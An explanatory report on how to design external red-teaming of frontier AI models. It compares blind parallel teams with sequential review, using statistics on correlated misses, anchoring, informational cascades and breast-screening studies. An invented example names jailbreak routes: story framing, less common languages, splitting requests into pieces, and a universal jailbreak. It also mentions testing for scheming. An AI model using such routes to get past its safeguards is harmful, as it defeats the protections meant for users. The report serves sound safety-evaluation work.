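# Blind parallel red teams and sequential review of frontier AI models: how to choose, run and cost each design

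## The two designs and what each is meant to prevent

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers commonly ask several groups to look for flaws in such a model before release, and sometimes again afterwards. In a blind parallel design, several teams test the same model in the same period, and none sees another's findings until all have reported. In a sequential review, teams or reviewers work in stages, and later stages receive some or all of the earlier results.

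### What red teaming is and who does it

A red team is a group that looks for a system's flaws by attacking or probing it as an adversary would. The idea comes from military planning. During the Cold War, the US military used designated "enemy" teams to expose weaknesses in its strategies before a real opponent could (WTOP, 2026). Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers took it from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the term broadly as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers.

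A developer gives testers a version of the model, instructions and a way to record what they find. The testers then try to make the model misbehave. They may write prompts by hand, hold long conversations that wear down its refusals, or use another AI model to generate attacks in bulk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical record, which contains the prompt, the model's response, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. Testers sometimes find problems nobody thought to look for. For example, red teamers found GPT-4o, a model that could converse aloud, unintentionally imitating the user's voice.

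People disagree about what counts as red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress-testing specific safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses it for experts exploring what a model can do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further and argues that hunting for clever "gotcha" failures misses the point, since a good exercise would also examine the developer's processes and incentives. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a model was red-teamed unless they also know what the testers were looking for.

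The developer's own staff usually come first. They know the model and have seen the early results. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first decisions about which areas to test. Outsiders follow: individual specialists in fields such as biology or law, academic groups, and firms that sell testing. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at two such firms described their work as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while other red teamers emphasised catching harmful content more, before the public sees it. Some outside organisations specialise more narrowly. METR, for instance, measures how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

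Governments also test models. The American counterpart of the UK institute is part of NIST and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the center should concentrate on. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and has stopped publishing its research.

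Almost all of this testing in the United States is voluntary. Under a federal order, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful models with it before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government also asked American developers not to show unreleased models to the British institute, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

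The review's organiser also decides whether testers may see one another's work. In computer security, testers work under written rules of engagement, which set out what they may attack and how. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red teaming has too few such formal procedures.

### Three teams and one model

In an invented example, a developer has built a chat assistant that should refuse to write malware. The assistant has three undiscovered flaws. It will write malware if the user wraps the request in a short story, asks in Welsh, or splits the program into small pieces that each look harmless. The developer can pay for three team-weeks of testing.

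Suppose teams A, B and C work in parallel, starting on the same Monday with the same version of the model and the same instructions. An information barrier (the rules and technical limits that keep one team's findings from another) separates them until all three have reported. Team A finds the story trick and the Welsh trick, Team B finds only the story trick, and Team C finds the story trick and the splitting trick. The organiser now has five reports of three flaws. The overlap, meaning any flaw that two or more teams reported separately, is the story trick.

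Now suppose the teams work one after another. Team A has the first week and again finds the story trick and the Welsh trick. It prepares a handover, the set of results, documents and tools that one stage passes to the next. Team B reads it, spends no time on stories, and discovers that a dozen other less common languages work as well as Welsh does. Team C builds on both teams' work and produces a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model past its safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. Nobody tries splitting a request into pieces, because by the second week everyone is thinking about languages.

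| | Side by side | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Story trick, Welsh | Story trick, Welsh |
| Team B | Story trick | A dozen more languages |
| Team C | Story trick, splitting | A universal jailbreak using languages |
| Calendar time | One week | Three weeks |
| Flaw nobody finds | None of the three | Splitting |

The blind round found one more flaw than the staged review, but the staged review found a worse one. A different invented case could easily have had the opposite result. All three blind teams might have stopped at the story trick, or Team C might have read the handover and deliberately looked for other flaws.

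Real reviews often mix the two designs. UK AISI describes a staged design inside a single organisation, starting with quick automated tests. If these suggest a worrying jump in ability, the institute moves to one or two weeks of partly manual work. If those results are also worrying, it moves to several weeks of full expert red teaming. An organiser could also run a blind round first and pool the findings for a later stage.

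### Three meanings of "independent"

Reviews of AI models often advertise independent testers, and the word can mean at least three things.

Independence can mean separation from the developer in money, employment and control. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work on standardised terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. In practice, the degree of separation varies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the results, and reviews and approves what they publish. A government institute avoids the commercial tie but may have a political one. Former officials told the Associated Press that the US center's leaders had been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics worry that its findings could be softened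 to benefit the industry.

It can also mean blinding, where a reviewer doesn't know what another reviewer found or concluded. Blinding doesn't depend on who pays the reviewers. Two groups of the developer's own employees, working in separate rooms with separate files, are blind to each other but not independent of the company. It is also common for reviewers to be outside the company but not blind. When outside laboratories tested GPT-5 before its release, they applied their own methods, but OpenAI gave them selected results from its own evaluations, so they weren't blind to what the developer had found.

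Finally, there is statistical independence, which concerns the pattern of what teams miss. Pick one of the model's flaws at random. The two teams' misses are independent if learning that Team A missed it tells you nothing about whether Team B did. In that case the chances multiply:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses)

If Team A misses 40% of the flaws, Team B misses 50%, and their misses are independent, then together they miss 20%. If the misses are not independent, the combined figure could be anywhere from zero, if each team catches everything the other misses, to 40%, if Team B misses everything Team A misses and so adds nothing to Team A's findings.

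No contract or information barrier can guarantee the 20%. Blinding prevents teams from overlooking the same things because they have talked to each other. But they may also have learned the same techniques or received the same instructions from the developer, and some flaws are hard for everybody to find. Flaws that several teams overlook together more often than chance would predict are called correlated misses, and they limit how much an extra team adds. If an organiser writes "three independent teams" in a report and means only that three outside firms did the work, readers still don't know whether the teams were blinded or whether their misses were correlated.

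### The failure each design guards against

Blind teams are meant to keep one early idea from steering everyone. This effect is called anchoring, the pull of a first number, answer or hypothesis on later judgments. In the example, Team C read two good reports about languages and kept testing languages, though nobody had told it to ignore split requests. An early report can also set the vocabulary and the severity scale, so that later testers file a new problem under an existing category or rate it against the first team's worst case.

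The barrier has to cover the organiser too. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area of testing a set of motivating questions or starting hypotheses, and they count it as a benefit that hypotheses "can anchor the findings". That is sensible if the aim is to cover a known list of worries. But if all the teams start with the same hypothesis, keeping them apart afterwards won't remove its influence.

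Staged review is meant to prevent two kinds of waste. The first is rediscovery. In the blind round, Teams B and C both spent time on a story trick that Team A had already found. The second is shallow testing. Each blind team stops at the first version of a flaw it can demonstrate, and no team has the time or material to learn how far the flaw extends. Team C could build its universal jailbreak only because two teams had already explored the model's flaws.

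Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, contains a version of each argument. It suggests giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities "to avoid redundant effort", and also says that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Both points are right, but it is hard to get the full benefit of both at once. If Team B reports the story trick after reading Team A's account of it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if Team B had found the trick independently. Whether a repeated finding is wasted effort or useful evidence depends on what the organiser wanted to learn.

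When early results decide whether testing continues, staging carries a further risk that the quick tests will miss a dangerous ability and the deeper stages will never begin. UK AISI considers it an open scientific question how far its quick tests can stand in for the expensive ones, and names false negatives as one way they might fail.

### Three jobs a review may have

Most people associate red teaming with finding unknown flaws. The testers have no list of right answers, and if they find nothing, the organiser can't directly tell whether the model is sound or the testers were unlucky. Success depends on how widely the teams search and how much their approaches differ.

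Judging a stated safety claim is a different task, because the developer has already asserted something, for example that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons, and has tests to support it. The reviewer asks whether the tests measure what they are supposed to and whether the conclusion follows. In one of Frontier Model Forum's examples, a quiz about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The reviewer may repeat some of the tests or conduct a methodology review, an outside check of the developer's tests and reasoning that does not involve repeating the tests. Either way, the reviewer must eventually see the developer's work, so blinding can only apply to other reviewers' opinions or to the order in which the reviewer sees the material.

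A third job is confirming that a repair works. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defences with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. To check a change like that, somebody who knows the old attack has to try it again, along with close variants. A fix-and-retest round, in which testers report flaws, the developer repairs them and testers try again, is therefore sequential. A fresh team without that history might still be useful for checking whether the repair created a flaw somewhere else.

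A single engagement can include all three jobs, but problems arise when people treat a result from one as a result from another. A team that spent its week confirming repairs has not shown that the model is free of unknown flaws, even if it reported no problems.

### Levels of access

What a team can find also depends on its access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers the whole system, so they can inspect its internal activity and retrain it on their own examples.

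Members of the public use a model with all its refusals and filters in place. Testers may instead get a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Even with black-box access, where testers see only outputs, they can learn what the model could do for someone who got past the released model's safeguards. NIST states that developers frequently supply the US center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early versions without safeguards do not represent how safe the released system will be, so a team testing the safeguards needs a version that has them.

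Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as further dimensions of access. Information ranges from almost nothing to details of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's internal test results. Time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The access and information given to each team affect both designs. If Team A can retrain the model and Team B has only a chat window, their reports may differ because of the access rather than the teams, so a blind round is easier to interpret when every team has the same access. A sequential review can start with a chat window and add access to the model's internals once there is a reason to examine them. Charnock and colleagues reasonably argue that seeing internal test results helps outsiders put their own results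 in context and spot the developer's blind spots. But outsiders who read those results also learn what the developer thought was worth testing, so they are no longer blind to the developer's work.

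## Deciding how many independent teams to use

An organiser who wants a blind round has to decide how many teams to pay for. The obvious formula is easy to use and too optimistic. Suppose each team finds a given flaw with chance p, and the teams' misses are statistically independent. One team misses the flaw with chance 1 − p, and n teams all miss it with chance (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one of n teams finds the flaw) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

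If each team independently has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, two teams will find it 75% of the time and five teams 97%. By this calculation, an organiser could always make up for mediocre teams by hiring more.

Nobody seems to have tested the formula on AI red teams by having many teams test the same model and counting what each added. The best evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have planted known faults in documents and programs and counted how many of the faults separate teams caught.

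### Nine teams and one document

*N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) proposed having several teams separately inspect the same requirements document, which sets out, before anyone writes the code, what a piece of software must do. The organiser then pools the faults they find. In this report's terms, this is a blind parallel design.

Two years later Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine teams a requirements document for a railway traffic control system, with a known number of planted faults. Each team of three final-year students had six hours. On average a single team found 35.1% of the faults, and all nine together found 77.8%. With p at 35.1%, the formula, which assumes the teams are independent, gives 98%, so the teams missed about 22% of the faults instead of the predicted 2%.

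*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) credits these figures to Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, but their paper, *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, reports them as the results of the 1992 experiment. Their description of the 1990 railway pilot mentions a 22-page document, 99 planted faults and nine teams, but their table lists ten teams for the pilot, so some of those details may belong to the later experiment.

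Kantorowitz and colleagues also ran their own trials, with much shorter documents and students at the Technion in Israel. In a two-page description of a costume shop's software, one team found on average 38.9% of the 18 planted faults, and seven teams together found 83.3%. In a three-page description of a missile launcher, one team found 36% and eight together found 76.4%. Giving the costume-shop teams 40 minutes instead of 20 made almost no difference, so lack of time can't explain what they missed. In the 20-minute trial, three of the faults were missing from all seven reports, and none of the others appeared in every report.

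Skill mattered a great deal. When the inspectors were students who had taken only two basic programming courses, one team found between 20% and 23% of the faults, and seven or eight teams found about 60%. Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results. In their model, any one team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, this chance falls in a straight line to zero as the faults get harder, and no number of teams with the same level of skill can find the remaining faults. The share of faults that could be found was about 80% for the final-year students and about 60% for the beginners. Under this model, three final-year teams would find 58% of the faults, roughly the share that seven teams of beginners found.

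Kantorowitz and colleagues guess that professionals can find at most 90% of faults. On that assumption, their model predicts that one team will find about 41%, two teams 57%, three 65%, four 70% and five 73%. They suggest that a manager compare the cost of the teams with the cost of the faults that would otherwise go undetected. This is sensible, but the model's ceilings come from small classroom exercises and are only approximate. For example, the final-year students in the costume-shop trials slightly exceeded theirs.

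### Why similar teams miss the same flaws

*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* attributes the gap between 98% and 78% to the students' nearly identical training and shared inspection method, which probably explain part of it. But Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that a gap will appear whenever some problems are harder than others, even if the teams never communicate. They studied separately written programs that fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to red teaming.

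Let θ be the chance that a team of a given kind misses a particular flaw. Some flaws have a high θ and some a low one. Two similar teams working separately both miss that flaw with chance θ². Averaging over all the flaws gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the independence figure. The variance measures how widely θ is spread around its mean, and it can't be negative. On average, similar teams therefore never do better than the result the independence formula gives, and they match it only if every flaw is equally hard.

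Suppose half of a model's flaws are easy to find and half are hard. A team misses 30% of the easy flaws and 90% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Two such teams both miss 9% of the easy flaws and 81% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If misses were independent, they would both miss only 60% × 60%, or 36%. The difference of nine percentage points is the variance in the miss rate across flaws, since each group's rate is 0.3 from the mean and 0.3² is 0.09.

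With more teams, the gap becomes very large. Nine teams would miss 1% of the flaws under independence, but they actually miss about 19%. They find practically all of the easy flaws but miss 39% of the hard ones. Reducing the overall miss rate to 1% would take 38 teams.

If Team A missed a flaw, that flaw is three times as likely to be hard as easy, so Team B's chance of missing it rises from 60% to 75%.

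"Hard" here means hard for teams of this kind. If every tester learned from the same published jailbreaks, a flaw that appears only in Welsh may have a very high θ for all of them and a low θ for a Welsh speaker. An organiser may therefore be able to reduce correlated misses by changing the kind of team.

### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of independence. In it, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as reliability calculations for N-version programming often assumed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used.

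In one experiment, 27 students in Virginia and California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to qualify. It then ran on a million more, and its answers were compared with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the cases right.

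Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. The expected figure can be calculated from the published test statistic. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved more than one program. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. The shared faults analysed at that stage all involved programs from both universities, so a local teacher's bad habits can't have caused them.

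Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's program was small, that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on average only 0.07% of the time, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The 200 test cases were an entry check on top of the programmers' own testing. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the critics' largest study used a 64-page specification that fixed many design choices, which left its programmers less room to differ.

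The strongest support for Knight and Leveson's result is a replication by a NASA-led team, which collected 20 programs from four universities, ran the statistical test and also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, was a member of that team. The critics hadn't shown that a better process would produce fewer shared failures, though they could still be right. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they had studied, and that others should be careful about assuming it elsewhere.

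Extra versions are still useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that when Knight and Leveson's programs were grouped in threes and their outputs put to a vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some single programs did better than some groups. A blind red-team round is also less demanding than a vote, because only one team has to find a flaw, provided the organiser can reproduce it.

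### Choosing teams by method

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to groups that work by different methods. Each flaw now has one θ for method A and another for method B, and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two together are then more likely to catch a flaw than if their misses were independent.

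In the example above, suppose a second method has the opposite strengths, missing 90% of the first group of flaws and 30% of the second. A single team using either method still misses 60% of the flaws overall, but a pair with one team using each method misses only 27% of each group.

| Number of teams | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, one method | Missed by all, two methods in equal numbers |
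|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 27% |
| 4 | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| 6 | 5% | 27% | 2% |

Two teams that use different methods do about as well as six that all use the same one. This is an extreme case, because real flaws don't fall into mirror-image groups.

Littlewood and colleagues looked for the effect in data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven students checked two programs by reading the code, and 36 tested them by running them. Each program contained eight planted faults. In the second program, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. For that program, two checkers would both miss 25.3% of the faults, and two testers would both miss 32.9%. A checker and a tester would both miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if they missed faults independently.

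The effect was smaller in the first program. A mixed pair would miss 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent, but less than two checkers (23.5%) or two testers (28.2%). Mixing methods can therefore help even when the pair does no better than it would if misses were independent. These figures are calculated from individual miss rates, because nobody worked in pairs.

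The 2025 nuclear study examined variety in both inspection method and field of study. Twenty-three undergraduates inspected requirements documents, sometimes with a checklist and sometimes with a tool that runs a model of the document through test scenarios. On medium-length documents, groups of four missed 32% of the defects when everyone used only the checklist, 15% when everyone used only the tool, and 4% when the group was split between the two. Mixing computer science and electrical engineering students made no detectable difference, at least in the pairs the study compared.

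The researchers formed those groups afterwards by combining individual results. The same 23 people recur in hundreds of combinations, so the evidence is weaker than the statistical tests make it look. The result for backgrounds also may not carry over to AI, where a biologist can recognise a dangerous answer about pathogens that an engineer would miss. In the experiment, both kinds of student had just had the same training in the same task. Still, an organiser who recruits people from varied professions but gives them all the same testing guide may get less variety than their professions suggest.

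If three firms all test an AI model by writing prompts by hand, the review comes close to using one method three times. It would often be better to have one firm write prompts, another run automated attacks and a third work in less common languages. The organiser should assign the methods, because teams left to choose may all choose the same one. The teams can still have equal access to the model, unless one of the methods requires its internals.

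Littlewood and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of places among methods. If the methods are equally good, both when used once and when repeated, it is best to use all of them and spread the places as evenly as possible. With five places and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

The condition about equal quality matters because a method can be different but bad. Suppose a third method misses 95% of the first group of flaws in the example and 85% of the second. It does better on the second group, while the original method does better on the first, so the covariance is negative. Yet pairing the two methods leaves 52.5% of the flaws undiscovered, compared with 45% when the original method is used twice. Littlewood and colleagues warn in their 2001 survey that people seldom know the strengths of their methods well enough to make this calculation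 in advance. An organiser who can't tell might assign one team to an untried method and the rest to methods with a track record.

### When to stop adding similar teams

The teams' reports provide a workable rule for when to stop adding teams. Dividing the number of flaws that only one team reported by the number of teams gives the number of new flaws the last team added, averaged over every choice of which team came last. Another team of the same kind should add no more than that on average. Once that many flaws are no longer worth the price of a team, it makes sense to stop adding similar teams and consider a different method.

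In the earlier chat-assistant example, only one of the three teams found the Welsh trick, and only one found splitting. Dividing these two flaws by the three teams gives about 0.7, so a fourth team of the same kind should find, on average, at most 0.7 new flaws in its week of work. That may well be worth a week of work if the flaw would let anyone write malware.

The estimate is very rough because it rests on so few flaws. If Team B had also tried Welsh, the figure would have dropped by half. The estimate also depends on what the organiser counts as one flaw. If one team reports a trick in Welsh and another reports it in Breton, adding another team looks more worthwhile when the organiser counts two flaws than when they count one.

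The worst mistake would be to conclude from a low yield that few flaws remain. In the example with easy and hard groups, which has 100 flaws in all, the first team finds 40, the second adds 15, the third 7 and the fourth about 5. The ninth adds only about 2, though 19 flaws still remain. The rule only shows when another team of the same kind would add little. Estimating how many flaws every team missed is a separate problem that belongs with merging the reports. After four similar teams, a fifth would add about 4 flaws, while a team with the opposite strengths would add about 23.

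Counting flaws also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a universal jailbreak. Even a flaw that only a rare input triggers can matter, because attackers search for such inputs and can tell others about them. In ordinary software, by contrast, it can be reasonable to ignore faults that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use. Organisers of red teams should weight flaws by the harm they could do, and might reasonably pay for another team even when they expect it to find very little.

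The calculation is still needed when automated attackers make extra red teams cheap. Ten runs of one attacking model with the same instructions are close to ten uses of a single method, and an organiser who counts them as ten independent teams will expect far too much of them. Language models have also made extra versions of a program cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

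## Deciding what a later reviewer may see

Earlier reports can anchor a later reviewer, but a reviewer without them may waste time rediscovering known flaws. The organiser of a sequential review has to choose which parts of the handover each later reviewer gets, and when. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from psychology, economics, breast screening and software engineering rather than tests of AI models.

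### Anchoring, slacking and deferring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among volunteers who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying volunteers for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

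People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think the students multiplied the first few numbers and didn't adjust far enough. A tester who works alone can also fixate on the first flaw they find, and AI auditing agents can fixate on their early ideas. An information barrier won't prevent this.

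Anchoring has held up well, though obviously random numbers have a smaller effect or none. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and it remains large after a correction for unpublished failures. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a forum post that reviews the replications, describes two experiments in which researchers rolled dice to produce the anchor and found no effect. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, uninformative anchors had a weaker effect, and people who felt they knew the subject anchored less.

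An earlier team's severity rating will probably anchor a later reviewer more strongly than a number from a roulette wheel would, because it comes from competent people who examined the same model. Moving the rating to an appendix is unlikely to help a reviewer who reads the appendix first. In the experiment with 1,968 people, a page break between the anchor and the question made little or no difference.

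A reviewer may also try less hard because someone else has already checked. Hiding the earlier result doesn't prevent this, since the reviewer still knows there was an earlier review. The first reviewer may also try less hard, expecting the next to catch any mistakes. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, acknowledge that they can't be sure their first readers would have read the same way without a second reader to catch what they missed. An organiser worried about effort should ask every team for a record of what it tried, including the attempts that failed.

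Sometimes, though, a reviewer is right to follow an earlier verdict. If a capable team spent a week on a model and found nothing seriously wrong, a later reviewer should take that into account. Some of what psychologists measure as anchoring may be reasonable deference of this kind. According to the forum post, the effect is large for quantities people know little about, such as the number of babies born in a day, and small for those they know something about, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. But while this deference makes the individual reviewer more accurate, it makes the reviews less informative as a group. The organiser thinks they have paid for another opinion, but the new review mostly repeats the last one.

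### What ten sign-offs are worth

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that even perfectly rational people can copy one another in this way. In an informational cascade, each person does best by following the people before them, whatever their own evidence shows.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten reviewers examine it in turn. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

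Reviewer 1 gets a "safe" result and signs off. If Reviewer 2 also gets "safe", he signs off too. If he gets "unsafe", his result cancels the one he can infer from Reviewer 1's signature, so he tosses the coin and signs half the time. If he signs, Reviewer 3 sees two signatures. Even if her own test comes out "unsafe", the model is 57% likely to be safe, so she signs as well. Reviewer 4 knows that she would have signed whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her signature. He therefore also signs whatever his own test shows, as does every reviewer after him.

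The value of the first two signatures is easy to calculate:

P(both sign, if the model is safe) = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

P(both sign, if it is unsafe) = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

P(safe, given both signatures) = 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 75%

Ten signatures in this row also give 75%, because the last eight add nothing. If ten blinded reviewers had all got "safe" results, the figure would be above 99.9%. The ten signatures may still feel very convincing. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people are most confident when their sources agree, even though sources often agree because they are redundant, and predictions from redundant sources are less accurate than those from independent ones.

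Across all cases, including those where the early reviewers disagree, a long sequence of reviewers reaches the right verdict about 75% of the time, hardly better than one reviewer alone. Nine blinded reviewers using a majority vote would be right 90% of the time.

In the model, passing on evidence as well as verdicts solves the problem. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, compare the row above with one in which everybody can also see the earlier test results. The evidence then keeps accumulating, and the group eventually settles on the right answer. They also note that people copy more readily when gathering their own evidence takes effort and is optional. This is a risk in red teaming, where a proper check can take weeks. In one of their real examples, patients turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the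 queue had done so.

Real reviewers usually write more than a one-word verdict, and some report what they found whatever earlier reviewers concluded. A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little evidence. A Reviewer 7 whose test was right 90% of the time would trust her own "unsafe" result over six earlier sign-offs. But if she went first, Reviewer 2 would do best to follow her whatever he found. So if an organiser can't avoid showing reviewers the earlier verdicts, it makes sense to put the strongest reviewer late in the sequence.

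### Second readers in breast screening

In many breast screening programmes, two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In some places the second reader knows the first reader's decision, and in others they don't. Cancers that appear in the next few years show roughly what the readers missed, so this is the closest thing to a field test of the two designs.

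Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, studied 87,487 screens in the south of the Netherlands between 2009 and 2011. The programme alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 83% with blinded second readers and 76% with non-blinded ones. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found at screening, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer. It also led to 0.6 fewer cancers found between screenings. The region later adopted blinded reading as standard, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*.

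A much larger English study, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), covers 1.1 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 39% of the time if blinded and 33% if not, so non-blinded readers seem to have followed their colleagues. Radiologists call it alliterative error when a reader follows a colleague who was wrong. Yet blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls, the opposite of the Dutch result.

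Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues studied a different kind of earlier opinion in *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*. In the Dutch programme, the technologists who take the X-rays also check them, and the computer warns the radiologist if a technologist saw something suspicious. The researchers hid these warnings from radiologists every other month for 20 months. When radiologists saw the warnings, they recalled more women but did not find more cancers.

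| | What the later reader might see | If one recalled and the other did not | Recalled, hidden / shown | Cancers per 1,000, hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klompenhouwer and colleagues | First reader's decision | Recall | 3.3% / 2.8% | 7.4 / 6.5 |
| *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* | First reader's decision | Arbitration | 4.0% / 4.2% | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Geertse and colleagues | Technologist's warning | Later review, with possible recall | 2.1% / 2.4% | 6.5 / 6.4 |

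None of the three differences in cancers found is statistically significant, although the Dutch difference in sensitivity is.

Much of the disagreement about recalls comes from the rule for settling disputes. In the first Dutch study, either reader could have a woman recalled, so the second reader's opinion mattered only when the first had not recalled her. Second readers who knew that the first had seen nothing wrong were apparently less willing to object. Fewer women came back for tests, and the programme missed more cancers.

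In England, a third reader or a group arbitrated when the two readers disagreed. If the second reader went along with a doubtful recall, the woman was usually called back for tests without arbitration or any other review. Blinding produced more disagreements, so the arbitrators had more chances to reject a false alarm.

The English researchers describe a follow-up by the Dutch group that supports this explanation. In it, a third reader reviewed the disagreements and decided which women to recall. With this arbitration, the recall rate would have been 2.2% with blinding and 2.3% without, and sensitivity would have been 76% with blinding and 73% without. Arbitration therefore removed the extra false alarms but also missed some real cancers. However, the third reader was working in retrospect, when no patient was waiting for the answer.

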